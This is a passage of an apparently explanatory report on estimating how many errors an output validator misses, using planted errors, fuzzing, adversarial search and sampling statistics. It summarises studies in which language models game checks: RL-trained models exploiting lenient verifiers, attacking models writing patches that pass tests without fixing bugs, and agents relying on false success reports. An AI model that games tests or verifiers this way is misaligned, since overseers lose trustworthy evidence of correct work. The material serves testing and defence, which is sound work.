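Harsher test inputs would catch more errors, but inputs that are too extreme make the check reject correct kernels. Two correct kernels can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different rounding errors, and with extreme inputs the difference exceeds the tolerance. When Du and colleagues rebuilt a published method that uses such inputs, it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They did better by choosing inputs according to which mutants each one caught. With two inputs per problem chosen this way, the check caught 94.8% of the mutants not used to choose them, compared with about 83% for the original five inputs.

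There is a little evidence that planted errors resemble real mistakes. Du and colleagues had a language model write fast kernels for 60 problems, and three were wrong. One did not compile. The other two, a crash from an unguarded memory read and a wrong value in a sum, matched kinds of error in the table. Two errors are too few to show that planted errors resemble real ones in general.

### One wrong argument in a tool call

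A value can also have the right type and be within range but still be wrong for the task. Gurram planted errors of this kind in the requests that AI agents send to software tools. In each run, a program intercepted the agent's first call and replaced one argument with another valid one. For example, it changed the city in a weather request from London to Manchester, moved a date by 180 days or substituted a different patient's number. The agent then received the result of the altered call and continued.

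Gurram compared each run containing a planted error with a run by the same model on the same task without one. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% without the error to 74.5% with it. A schema check cannot catch these errors, because every altered call fits the schema. Gurram also tried a simple monitor that stops an agent after repeated tool errors. It fired in 3.2% of 374 runs with a planted error and in 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without one.

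A check that compares the arguments with the request, for example whether the city matches the one the user named, would target these errors. Such a check separated altered from unaltered runs in Gurram's data, but partly because the experiment had replaced exactly the values the check compares.

The 22-point rise is an average over models that behaved very differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate barely changed, from 94.9% of tasks without the planted error to 95.4% with it, because 165 of its 175 runs had no tool output to alter. It usually wrote its tool call and a made-up final answer in the same reply, and Gurram's software then ended the run without executing the call. GPT-4o-mini's error rate also changed little, mostly because its calls were malformed or never ran.

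In the 376 pairs where the altered call ran without errors, wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This is closer to the effect of an error that gets through, but it isn't a clean comparison, because the pairs were selected based on what happened after Gurram planted the error. The seven models are also old, and newer ones may be better at noticing when a forecast is for the wrong city.

The size of the measured effect depended on how Gurram judged the answers. The figures above come from a program that compares the calls and the values in the final answer with the correct ones. When a panel of three language models judged the answers using only a description of the task, the rise was 2.5 points. A crude text comparison showed a fall of 3.2 points, since an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the description. Someone who used either method to confirm planted errors would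 have concluded that most of them did no harm.

### Whether the planted error arrived

Unless an experiment records whether each planted error took effect, it can count an agent that never received the error as one that resisted it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by checking every run. It planted false information in the tool replies sent to agents during simulated shop and airline tasks. The four kinds of error were a changed return date, a changed payment type, a changed option on an ordered item, and a false report that a booking had been changed. The error took effect and reached the agent in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

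They also recorded whether the agent had seen evidence against the false information before using it. In the main set of 141 runs with a false report of success, the agent relied on the report in 101. In 57 of these, it never saw that the booking was unchanged, and in 27 it saw this only after relying on the report. In the other 17, it had already looked up the booking and seen that nothing had changed, so only these runs show an agent disregarding evidence it had.

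Some of the errors a validator misses could be caught with data it can already look up, as with an error in the order's currency. Others pass because the data needed to catch them never reach the validator, as with a promise that exists only in an email.

He and colleagues tested several automatic checks on 120 runs with a planted error and 40 without. A schema validator that read the tools' replies flagged none of the 160. This result was inevitable because the researchers had designed the errors to fit the schema, just as the argument-graph validator's perfect score came from planting only defects that its rules covered. Another check, which used regularities that a program had extracted from correct database records, flagged 103 of the 120 runs with an error and none of the 40 without. This suggests that a validator with rules about how values relate to one another could catch many errors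 that a schema allows, although the tasks came from only two simulated businesses.

### Why a mutation score is not coverage

A validator's mutation score, the share of planted errors it catches, depends on which errors are planted. Suppose the shop plants 300 errors in correct records, split equally among malformed records, out-of-range values and plausible but wrong values. The validator catches all 100 malformed records, 90 of the out-of-range values and five of the plausible but wrong values, so its mutation score is 195 / 300, or 65%.

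Coverage depends on the model's real errors, and the model has no reason to make the three kinds equally often. To estimate coverage, multiply the share of mutants caught in each kind (d) by that kind's share of the real errors (w), and add the results:

estimated coverage = w₁·d₁ + w₂·d₂ + w₃·d₃

| Kind of error | Mutants caught | Share of real errors, model A | Share of real errors, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
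| Malformed | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Out of range | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| All | 65% | 79% caught | 41% caught |

The same validator, with the same mutation score, would catch about four in five of model A's errors but only two in five of model B's.

The 16.9% for GPU kernels needs the same caution. Arithmetic mutants make up 45% of the total because such code contains many plus and times signs for the rewriting rules to change. If the six kinds of error were equally common, the check would accept about 28% of faulty kernels.

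#### Finding the real mix

The weights for each error type have to come from a sample that includes accepted records, because the rejection log leaves out the errors the validator missed. Suppose model B produces 1,000 wrong records, of which 600 are plausible. The validator rejects 200 malformed records, 180 that are out of range and 30 that are plausible but wrong. Plausible errors are then 7% of the log, though they are 60% of all errors. Using the log's proportions as weights would give an estimated coverage of 89%, when it is really 41%.

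Public benchmarks give only a rough idea of the mix. *The Structured Output Benchmark* found unreadable JSON in fewer than 2% of records for 19 of its 21 models, and the largest problem was wrong values in a correct structure. That is closer to model B. But GPT-OSS 20B produced unreadable JSON in 13.2% of its records, so a team using it would have a different mix.

#### Planting realistic errors

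Weighting helps only if the planted errors of each kind resemble the real ones. *Ranked by the Matcher* (2026) describes a system that extracts entities, and the relations between them, from reports on cyber threats. A hand-written check that rejects impossible combinations of types flagged 75 wrong types, about one for every eight of the 600 entities whose type disagreed with the correct answer. The check could have had a perfect score for wrong types if a tester had planted only impossible combinations, but most of the real errors were combinations that could have been right.

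The shop could make the same mistake with amounts. If it replaces the correct €20 with a random amount up to €1,000, 92% of the mutants exceed the order total of €80 and the validator rejects them. A language model is more likely to copy the wrong number from the email, such as the order total. The shop would get better mutants by taking wrong amounts, order numbers and currencies from the same correspondence.

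Planting many errors of exactly the same type adds little. The validator is deterministic, so if it accepts one output that refunds the full order total instead of the promised amount, it will accept 100 of them. It is better to cover many types with a few errors each.

The breakdown by kind is useful even without weights, because the 95 plausible errors that passed show the shop where it needs new rules.

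## Searching for wrong outputs that pass

Planted errors test a validator only on mistakes that somebody has thought of. In a search, a program or a model generates many candidate outputs and the tester keeps any wrong ones that the validator accepts, so nobody has to think of the mistakes in advance.

A single wrong record that the validator accepts proves that it has a gap. The number of such records is a poor measure of how much the gap matters, because the search may produce records that the shop's model would never write. Finding none doesn't prove that the validator has no gaps, since a better search might find one.

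Three common ways to search are to generate inputs at random or from a grammar, to compare a loose validator with a strict one, and to let a model look for outputs that pass. All three require a way to tell which accepted outputs are wrong. This is usually the hard part, because a team with a program that could do it reliably would use that program as its validator.

### Generating records at random

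Testers have long used fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, to find crashes. In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) recommend it for programs that check proofs about software, and their prototype found several problems in one such program.

Random characters would be a poor test of the refund validator, because hardly any of them form readable JSON and the rest never reach the rules. It is better to generate records from a grammar, a description of how to build a well-formed one. The fuzzer picks at random among everything the grammar allows, including values that a person wouldn't think to try. Suppose the shop had written its limits on the amount like this:

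```
if amount <= 0 or amount > total:
    reject("amount out of range")
```

Python's JSON reader accepts `NaN` ("not a number"), a special value for undefined results, and gives it the same type as a decimal number. Every size comparison with NaN is false, so neither rejection condition holds and the record passes. The version `if not (0 < amount <= total)` looks equivalent but rejects the record.

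A fuzzer can easily detect that a refund of NaN is wrong. It can also check a few properties that every correct refund has, such as being a whole number of cents. But it can't detect that €80 should have been €20 without information about what the agent promised. Fuzzing is therefore good at finding badly written rules and odd formats, but poor at finding plausible wrong values.

### Comparing two validators

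A tester can also check a program's outputs by comparing them with another program's. In this method, called differential testing, the tester runs both programs on the same inputs and examines every disagreement. A disagreement between only two programs shows that at least one is wrong, but someone still has to find out which. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes using the method on a set of C programs for medical signals, which the project had rewritten in seven languages. A fuzzer generated random recordings and ran randomly chosen tools on them. The new code was at fault when only some of the seven versions differed from the C program, and the C program was at fault when all seven agreed with one another but not with it.

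*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) combines fuzzing with this kind of comparison to study verifiers used to reward a model during training. The verifiers check mathematical answers, tool calls in JSON and short programs. For each of these, Ray wrote a faulty verifier with deliberate but realistic bugs and a strict one without them, then generated wrong outputs from templates.

The tool calls are the closest to the shop's refund records. They schedule an event, send an email or run a search. The faulty verifier made sure that the required fields were present, but it had four bugs:

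- It did not check the tool's name or the values in the fields.
- It ignored unexpected fields.
- If a field appeared twice, it kept only one of the values.
- It would pick a JSON object out of surrounding text.

The repeated field could cost the shop money. If a record gives the amount first as 80 and then as 20, Python's JSON reader keeps the last value, so the validator checks a refund of €20. If the payment program's reader keeps the first value, the shop pays €80.

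Ray ran the test ten times with different samples of 500 wrong tool calls. The faulty tool-call verifier accepted 86.9% of them on average, and the strict one accepted none. The other faulty verifiers accepted 83.2% of wrong outputs for mathematics and 55.7% for programs. Ray then repaired the tool-call verifier one step at a time.

| What the verifier checks | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
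| Required fields are present | 437 |
| Also the tool's name | 374 |
| Also the values in the fields | 187 |
| Also that there are no unexpected fields | 124 |
| Also that no field appears twice | 62 |
| Also that the output is nothing but the JSON object | 0 |

The counts are close to multiples of 62.5, an eighth of 500, and Ray lists eight kinds of wrong call. It looks as though each kind was equally common and each repair removed whole kinds. If so, the 87% means only that the faulty verifier missed seven of the eight kinds. It is not an estimate of how often a real model's errors would pass.

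The strict verifier also has an advantage over the shop's validator, because it is given the expected tool and values. The last three repairs don't need that information, and they removed 187 of the 437 misses. The shop could add those repairs to its validator in a few lines of code.

Some repairs to the other verifiers did not reduce the number of wrong outputs accepted. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the wrong answers accepted from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for contradictory answers left the number at 28, and a stricter comparison of numbers brought it to zero. For programs, the function-name check and the time limit were added last, when no wrong programs were still being accepted. They might have reduced the number if they had been added earlier.

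#### How long the search takes

Ray also measured how many attempts a search needs to find a wrong output that the validator accepts, using only the validator's verdicts. For tool calls, the search needed at most two attempts in 98 of 100 trials and at most four in all of them. For mathematics, it needed at most two attempts in 94 of 100 trials and at most four in all of them.

These numbers are less alarming than they look. If a share p of the candidates are wrong and pass, then n random attempts find at least one with probability

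1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.87 probability (p) of success, at least one of two attempts will succeed 98% of the time, so blind guessing would have done about as well. If only one candidate in 10,000 exposed a gap, the search would need about 7,000 attempts for a 50% chance of finding one.

Ray then let two simple learning programs choose among the templates, rewarding them whenever the faulty verifier accepted an output. For tool calls, both ended with a perfect reward, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of one program's outputs and 18% of the other's. The experiment used no language model, and the programs could only choose from a fixed pool of templates.

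#### Real open-source validators

Finally, Ray ran some of the generated outputs through three existing validators. Two check mathematical answers, and the third, jsonschema, is a Python library that checks data against a JSON schema.

| Validator | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs accepted | Outputs it could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| Checker based on SymPy, an algebra library | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
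| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | None tested | 0 of 80 |

All ten outputs that math-verify missed contained the right number but no marked final answer. Ray's strict verifier requires the marker, but a team that doesn't care about it might not call these outputs wrong.

The perfect result for jsonschema means almost nothing. As Ray points out, jsonschema could not read any of the 80 outputs, so the test never reached its rules, and a program that rejected everything would have scored the same. A search should therefore record why the validator rejected each output and include some correct outputs that it ought to accept.

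### Disagreements that are not misses

The shop could use the same method by writing a stricter version of its validator, running it on the 9,200 accepted records it has stored, and reading the ones that the stricter version rejects. Some of the rejected records will be correct.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) classified 2,821 programs that a small model had written and that passed a loose set of tests but failed a strict one. Under written rules that a person had approved, only 47.6% of the programs were wrong. In the other cases, the strict tests had usually rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required one of several reasonable conventions or timed out. An earlier round had put the share of wrong programs at 68.8%, which fell as Zhang found more faults in the strict tests.

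Verifiers can also disagree mainly about correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four configurations of mathematics verifiers on correct answers rewritten in other forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors. The audit also found that one verifier accepts any number within 0.01% of the right answer, so once the right answer reaches 10,000, it accepts a wrong answer that is off by one. The GPU check instead used a fixed tolerance of 0.01, which hid errors in very small numbers.

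Two validators can also agree on a wrong verdict. For example, a stricter version of the refund validator will accept the €80 too if it still has no access to the agent's promise.

### Asking a language model for wrong answers

A language model can look for gaps more cleverly than a fuzzer because it can read the rules and write outputs that fit them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used this method on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. Each task's verifier is a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. The attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the real repair, and wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. One of these patches set the required security variables only for the exact file names that appear in the test.

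A model trying to write a wrong patch may write a correct one, which then passes. Rajan therefore compared every passing patch with the real repair, line by line and by running the two on 6 to 12 inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 had passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of these its only passing patches were identical to the real repair or trivially different from it. Without the comparison, Rajan would have reported gaps in 28.6% of tasks instead of 22.4%.

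| Attacking model | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently from the real repair | Same, on a case the bug report mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the repair | 32.0% | 10.2% |

(The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs.)

The tests were the same in every row, so the percentage depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can be valid even if it differs from the real repair on some unusual input.

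Closing the gaps was harder than finding them. Rajan had a language model write 105 new tests to block the wrong patches, but 65 of them also rejected the real repair. A model used as a judge classified seven of eight tasks as now repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Anyone who adds a rule after a search should run it on known correct outputs as well as on the wrong output that prompted it.

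Rajan's other results show that the rate of successful attacks is a poor estimate of how often accepted patches are wrong. On DeepSWE, the benchmark of software changes, a single round of attacks found gaps in 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Among 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted in good faith, Rajan's review confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The first figure counts tasks and the second counts patches, and both are minimums.

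Attacks also miss gaps that planted errors reveal. Rajan altered correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, for example by scaling the numbers, and five of the graders accepted a clearly wrong result. One accepted a table in which every location was NaN. The attacking models had found none of these five gaps, probably because they were looking for shortcuts rather than unchecked values.

People also search for ways past the safety filters on AI systems, and the companies that run those filters commission such searches themselves.

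### Training a model against the validator

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the verifier accepts a wrong output, training makes that output more likely too. Training is therefore a search for gaps in the verifier, even if nobody intends it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large training run whose developers audited their tasks and verifiers beforehand but still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during training.

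*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an early comparison of verifiers in training, found that more than 99% of the mathematical answers accepted by hand-written rules were correct, but that the rules rejected 14% of correct answers, mostly because of unusual formats. Models that acted as verifiers recognised more of the correct answers. But one that the researchers had specially trained as a verifier failed after about 450 training steps, because the model under training had learned to get answers accepted by writing a single character such as `{` or long stretches of gibberish. This verifier had been more accurate on a fixed set of answers than the model it was built from, which had no such training, so its accuracy on that test did not predict how reliable it would be during training.

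#### The policy-rule experiment

Usually nobody knows the true score during training, because the verifier is the only measure available. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a case where a program can calculate the true score exactly. A policy goes through a list of rules to decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, based on features such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to check every one.

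Before training anything, the researchers deleted one of the eight rules at a time from the verifier's copy of the policy, which is equivalent to leaving a requirement out of the specification. Deleting the least important rule changed 2.3% of the decisions, and deleting the most important changed 10.1%. These percentages were calculated as if all combinations were equally common, which they would not be in real requests.

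They then trained a small language model to explain the policy's decisions by naming the features responsible. The true score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the named features that matter) and recall R (the share of the deciding features that the explanation names):

F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

One of the verifiers was too lenient because it checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. Suppose three features determine a decision and the rest are irrelevant. An explanation that names just those three has a true score of 1. An explanation that names eight, including the three, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its true score is 0.55. The verifier gave both explanations full marks.

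The model learned to name more features. After 150 training steps, the lenient verifier's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

Training against a verifier with a missing rule did no measurable harm, and the true score reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs. This is because training depends mostly on which of several outputs scores higher, and in the audit a verifier with one missing rule scored the worse of two explanations higher only 2% to 4% of the time. The lenient verifier did so 21% of the time.

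The researchers repeated the lenient-verifier experiment ten times with other software, models and settings. The true score ended below the exact verifier's every time, though the difference was clear in only seven runs. The gap was also much smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10 instead of 0.22, and the researchers could not explain why. No model had more than about four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

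#### The leaky-test experiment

Rajan's audit measured tests but not their effect on training, and in an early version Rajan called for an experiment on that effect. Zhang ran one, setting the main predictions and criteria before collecting the data. Zhang trained each of three small models twice on the same 250 short programming problems, once with the original tests, about three per problem, and once with about a hundred extra tests per problem.

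For the model Zhang examined most closely, the loose tests inflated the training score by 8.37 percentage points. But training it on the strict tests instead of the loose ones raised its score on new problems by only 0.20 points, and Zhang estimated that the gain was probably at most 0.75 points. The share of accepted programs that the strict tests would have rejected did not grow over 400 training steps. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with the other two models, although the test could have missed a modest rise for one of them.

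The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so training had apparently not taught the models to exploit the tests. Zhang could also predict on which problems the mistakes would earn rewards. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs per problem, and Zhang recorded the share of accepted programs that the strict tests rejected. The ranking of problems by this share closely matched their ranking during training, with a correlation of 0.80.

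#### When errors in a verifier do harm

Gupta and Joshi's synthesis helps to explain why the lenient verifier did damage and the loose tests did not. Its main conclusion is that the kind of error matters more than the rate. If a verifier makes random mistakes, a correct output earns a reward with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability m, where f is the false rejection rate and m the miss rate. The difference between the two is

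J = 1 − m − f

As long as J is above zero, correct outputs earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so the model still learns, but more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In one of the studies, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered one model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

The damage is much greater when the model can find a trick that reliably earns a reward. In another study, a flaw triggered by the word "python" left the model with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. A flaw that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it earned too little reward. Naming extra features is a reliable trick, since it works on every question. No trick this general worked on the loose programming tests, because each problem had its own wrong programs that happened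 to pass.

With the shop's full table, J is 1 − 0.20 − 0.01, or 0.79. Even at this high a value, the reassuring results on random errors don't apply, because the validator is deterministic and so its misses are not random.

The synthesis also compares the errors of different verifiers. In one test on mathematical answers, hand-written rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. These rules had the right answer to compare with, so the test doesn't show that hand-written rules in general rarely miss errors. Gupta and Joshi note that rules that check only a stand-in for correctness tend to accept too much, and most of the refund validator's rules are of that kind.

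The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. None trained agents that act over many steps.

### Validators that no model trains against

The shop uses a finished model that isn't rewarded for getting records accepted. A collapse like those in the training experiments is therefore unlikely, and the lenient verifier's fall from 0.731 to 0.667 has no direct counterpart in the shop.

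The result on missing rules doesn't carry over to the shop either, but this time the risk is greater in the shop than in training. A missing rule was harmless in training because the verifier still ranked most explanations correctly. The shop pays refunds based on individual decisions, so every wrong decision that passes because a rule is missing can cost money.

Weaker pressures can also favor wrong outputs that pass in the shop's records. Each retry gives the model another chance to produce something that passes. A developer who keeps rewording the prompt until rejections fall is also selecting for outputs that pass, which may not be correct. The supplier may have trained the model against a schema checker much like the shop's own. If the shop pays every claim under €20 without question, some customers will eventually notice.

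The search methods carry over best because they need only the validator and some outputs. Zhang's check before training is the most useful for the shop because it samples the model's actual outputs and applies a stricter test to those the validator accepts. A fuzzer produces stranger records, but the shop can then check its stored outputs for the same fault. For example, it can count how many of the 9,200 accepted records contain a repeated field, if it kept the model's original text. A rule against repeated fields is worth adding even if the count is zero, because it takes only a few lines of code and a later model might repeat fields.

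## Estimating the miss rate by sampling accepted outputs

Every miss is among the shop's 9,200 accepted records, so the direct way to estimate the miss rate is to read a sample of them and compare it with the emails. No other method measures misses in real use, because the rejection log leaves them out, a tester chooses the proportions of planted errors, and a search may produce records the model would never write.

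The records have to be a random sample. Customer complaints cost nothing to collect, but customers are more likely to report some errors than others. Suppose that 124 of the 184 misses were overpayments and 60 were underpayments. If half of the underpaid customers complain and one in twenty of the overpaid ones do, the shop hears about 36 misses. It would conclude that its validator misses a fifth as many errors as it does. It would also think that five in six misses were underpayments, when about a third were.

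It is better to have a program pick 300 records at random from the whole month than to use the latest 300, or 300 that look odd to somebody, because those may not be representative. The reviewer needs the full correspondence, the list of requirements and the shop's refund history, because a duplicate refund looks correct on its own. It probably helps to work out the right refund from the emails before looking at the model's record, since a plausible record is easy to agree with.

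### The range around an estimate

Suppose the reviewer finds six wrong records among the 300. The best estimate of the residual error rate is then 2.0%, or 184 misses in 9,200 records. Another random sample might have contained three wrong records or ten, so the estimate needs a range. A good choice for rare errors is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of records reviewed, p is the share found wrong, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the shop drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval here is 0.9% to 4.3%, or 85 to 395 misses. The simpler formula in most textbooks, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.4% to 3.6%. It fails when the reviewer finds no errors, because it then gives an interval of 0% to 0%.

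The validator caught 720 wrong records and missed an estimated 184, so its coverage is about 720 / (720 + 184), or 80%. With 395 misses it would be 65%, and with 85 it would be 89%. In practice the 720 is also an estimate, from a sample of rejected records. If the true figure could be anywhere from 660 to 755, coverage could be anywhere from 63% to 90%. That range is only slightly wider, because most of the uncertainty comes from the sample of accepted records.

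| Records reviewed | Found wrong | Misses in 9,200 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 51 to 644 | 53% to 93% |
| 300 | 6 | 85 to 395 | 65% to 89% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 124 to 272 | 73% to 85% |

Reading four times as many records roughly halves the range, but at two minutes a record it takes 40 hours instead of ten. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the decision. If the shop would add a rule for promised amounts at any coverage below 90%, 300 records are enough.

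A sample of this size gives little information about how common each type of error is, which the shop needs to know if it wants to weight the results of planted errors. Six errors in one sample might be four wrong amounts and two duplicates, while the next sample might have two wrong amounts and four duplicates. At a rate of 2%, the shop would have to review about 2,500 accepted outputs to find 50 real errors.

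### When the reviewer finds nothing

Accepted records can include misses even when a random sample of them contains no errors. If a share p of the accepted records is wrong, the chance that n random ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, a result called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 records without an error, the residual error rate could still be as high as 1%, which is 92 misses.

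The rule is best known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read about complication rates of zero, and stated it for samples of more than 30. For example, a surgeon who has done 50 operations without a serious complication cannot rule out a risk of 6%.

The same formula shows how large a sample has to be for very rare errors. If 0.01% of outputs fail, detecting at least one failure takes about 92,000 prompts for 99.99% confidence and about 30,000 for 95%. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, puts the number for 99.99% confidence at roughly 10,000, but that many prompts would produce at least one failure only 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.63.

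The upper limit is also a poor number to budget with. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not yet occurred, argues that using such limits to be cautious may backfire in later decisions. It recommends using everything already known about the rate and considering the whole range of possible values. If a wrong refund costs €50, the rule of three suggests losses of up to €4,600, but that is close to the worst plausible case, and the shop should expect to lose less. Suppose last month's sample of 300 contained six errors and little has changed since. Pooling the two months gives six errors in 600, so the expected rate is 1%. If the shop has since added a rule for promised amounts, the old sample counts for less, though how much less is a matter of judgement.

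### Rare and costly errors

A simple random sample can easily miss the errors that cost the most. Suppose 200 of the 9,200 accepted refunds are for more than €500. A random sample of 300 would contain six or seven of them. If ten of the 200 are wrong, the sample has a 72% chance of including none of those ten.

Stratified sampling fixes this by dividing the records into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each.

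| Refund | Accepted | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated misses | Cost per miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €500 | 9,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 180 | €40 | €7,200 |
| Over €500 | 200 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 10 | €700 | €7,000 |

Multiplying each group's error rate by the group's size and adding the results gives a total of 190 misses, or 2.1%. Dividing the nine errors by the 300 reviews would give 3%, or 276 misses, which is too high because the sample deliberately overrepresents large refunds.

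How to divide the 300 reviews depends on what the shop wants to know. The most precise estimate of the total cost comes from making each group's sample proportional to

N · c · √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of records in the group, c is the cost of a miss and p is the expected error rate. With the figures in the table, that is 50,400 for small refunds and about 30,500 for large ones, so 187 reviews should go to the small refunds and 113 to the large. If the shop only wants the number of misses, c drops out and the large refunds get just ten reviews. The rates have to come from an earlier review or a guess, but a rough guess will do, because a poor allocation makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

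Reviewing more large refunds makes the estimate for small refunds less precise. With 200 small refunds reviewed, the range for that group alone is about 70 to 450 misses, wider than the range from the simple sample.

Besides dividing the records by amount, it is useful to separate those accepted after a retry, since they may come from the hardest emails.

#### Coverage in fault-tolerant computing

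Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers, which keep working when a part fails, have long had the same problem. They use "coverage" to mean the share of faults that a computer's protective mechanisms handle, and they estimate it by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and recording what happens. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, combined the results of such experiments with a model of how faults occur in service. The shop takes the same step when it weights planted errors by how often each kind occurs in practice.

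If the mechanism has 99.9% coverage, a thousand random injections produce about one failure, so the engineers learn very little from most injections. One remedy is to divide the possible faults into strata. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (Powell, Cukier and Arlat) builds on an earlier paper that studied estimates from such strata and from sampling all the possible faults at once. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) examines what estimates and confidence limits such experiments support.

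Choosing weights is easier for the shop than for engineers who inject faults. Those engineers need to know how often each kind of fault occurs in service, which may be hard to find out. The shop reviews records that the model actually wrote, so it can count the accepted records in each group and use those counts as weights.

### Mistakes by the reviewer

So far the reviewer has been perfect. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches a share s of the wrong records and wrongly flags a share g of the good ones. If t is the true share of wrong records, then

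measured rate = t·s + (1 − t)·g

and solving for t gives

t = (measured rate − g) / (s − g)

If a reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of good records, a measured rate of 2% implies a true rate of (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.3%, which is 116 misses instead of 184. The reviewer overlooks a fifth of the errors but still reports too many, because good records so outnumber wrong ones that a 1% rate of false flags produces about three of the six flags in the sample.

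The correction also widens the interval from 0.9–4.3% to 0–4.2%, because at the lower end false flags alone could account for everything the reviewer found.

Removing the false flags takes less work than correcting the estimate for them. A second person can check the six flagged records in 15 minutes. If three of the flags turn out to be wrong, the measured rate is 1%. Dividing by 0.8 to account for errors the first reviewer overlooked gives 1.25%. That division still requires knowing the share of errors the first reviewer catches, here 80%, because the second person checks only flagged records.

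One way to find that figure is to add records with planted errors to those under review and count how many the reviewer catches. However, planted errors may be more obvious than real ones. If the reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, the true miss rate is 1.7% rather than 1.25%, a difference of about 38 misses.

### Two reviewers and the errors neither finds

Two reviewers can show how many errors both have overlooked, without any planting. Suppose they independently read the same 2,000 accepted records. One finds 30 errors and the other 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer therefore found 18 of the second reviewer's 24, or 75%. If that reviewer is equally good at finding all the other errors, then the 30 are 75% of the total, which makes the total 40. In general,

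estimated total = n₁·n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors that each reviewer found and m is the number that both found. The two lists contain 36 different errors, so about four are still unseen.

Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark them and let them go, and the share of marked animals in the next catch indicates the size of the population. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method's history in software. In 1972, Mills proposed planting defects in a program and treating them as the marked animals. If testers find 16 of 20 planted defects and 24 real ones, the estimated number of real defects is 24 × 20/16, or 30. Musa and colleagues later objected that planted defects are much easier to find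 than real ones. In 1973, Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester. Eick and colleagues were the first to apply the method to software inspections, in which several people check the same document for defects. They had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose the 2,000 records contain 60 errors, 30 easy ones that each reviewer finds 90% of the time and 30 hard ones that each finds 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 33 errors, 25.5 of which the other also finds. The formula then estimates about 43 errors in total, with about two missed by both reviewers, when they actually both missed about 20.

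In the extreme case, neither reviewer can find certain errors at all. If agents make some promises by phone, for example, reviewers who read only the emails can't find errors involving those promises, and the estimate leaves them out however many there are. The estimate also comes out too low if the reviewers talk to each other, because their lists then overlap more. If one concentrates on amounts and the other on order numbers, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high.

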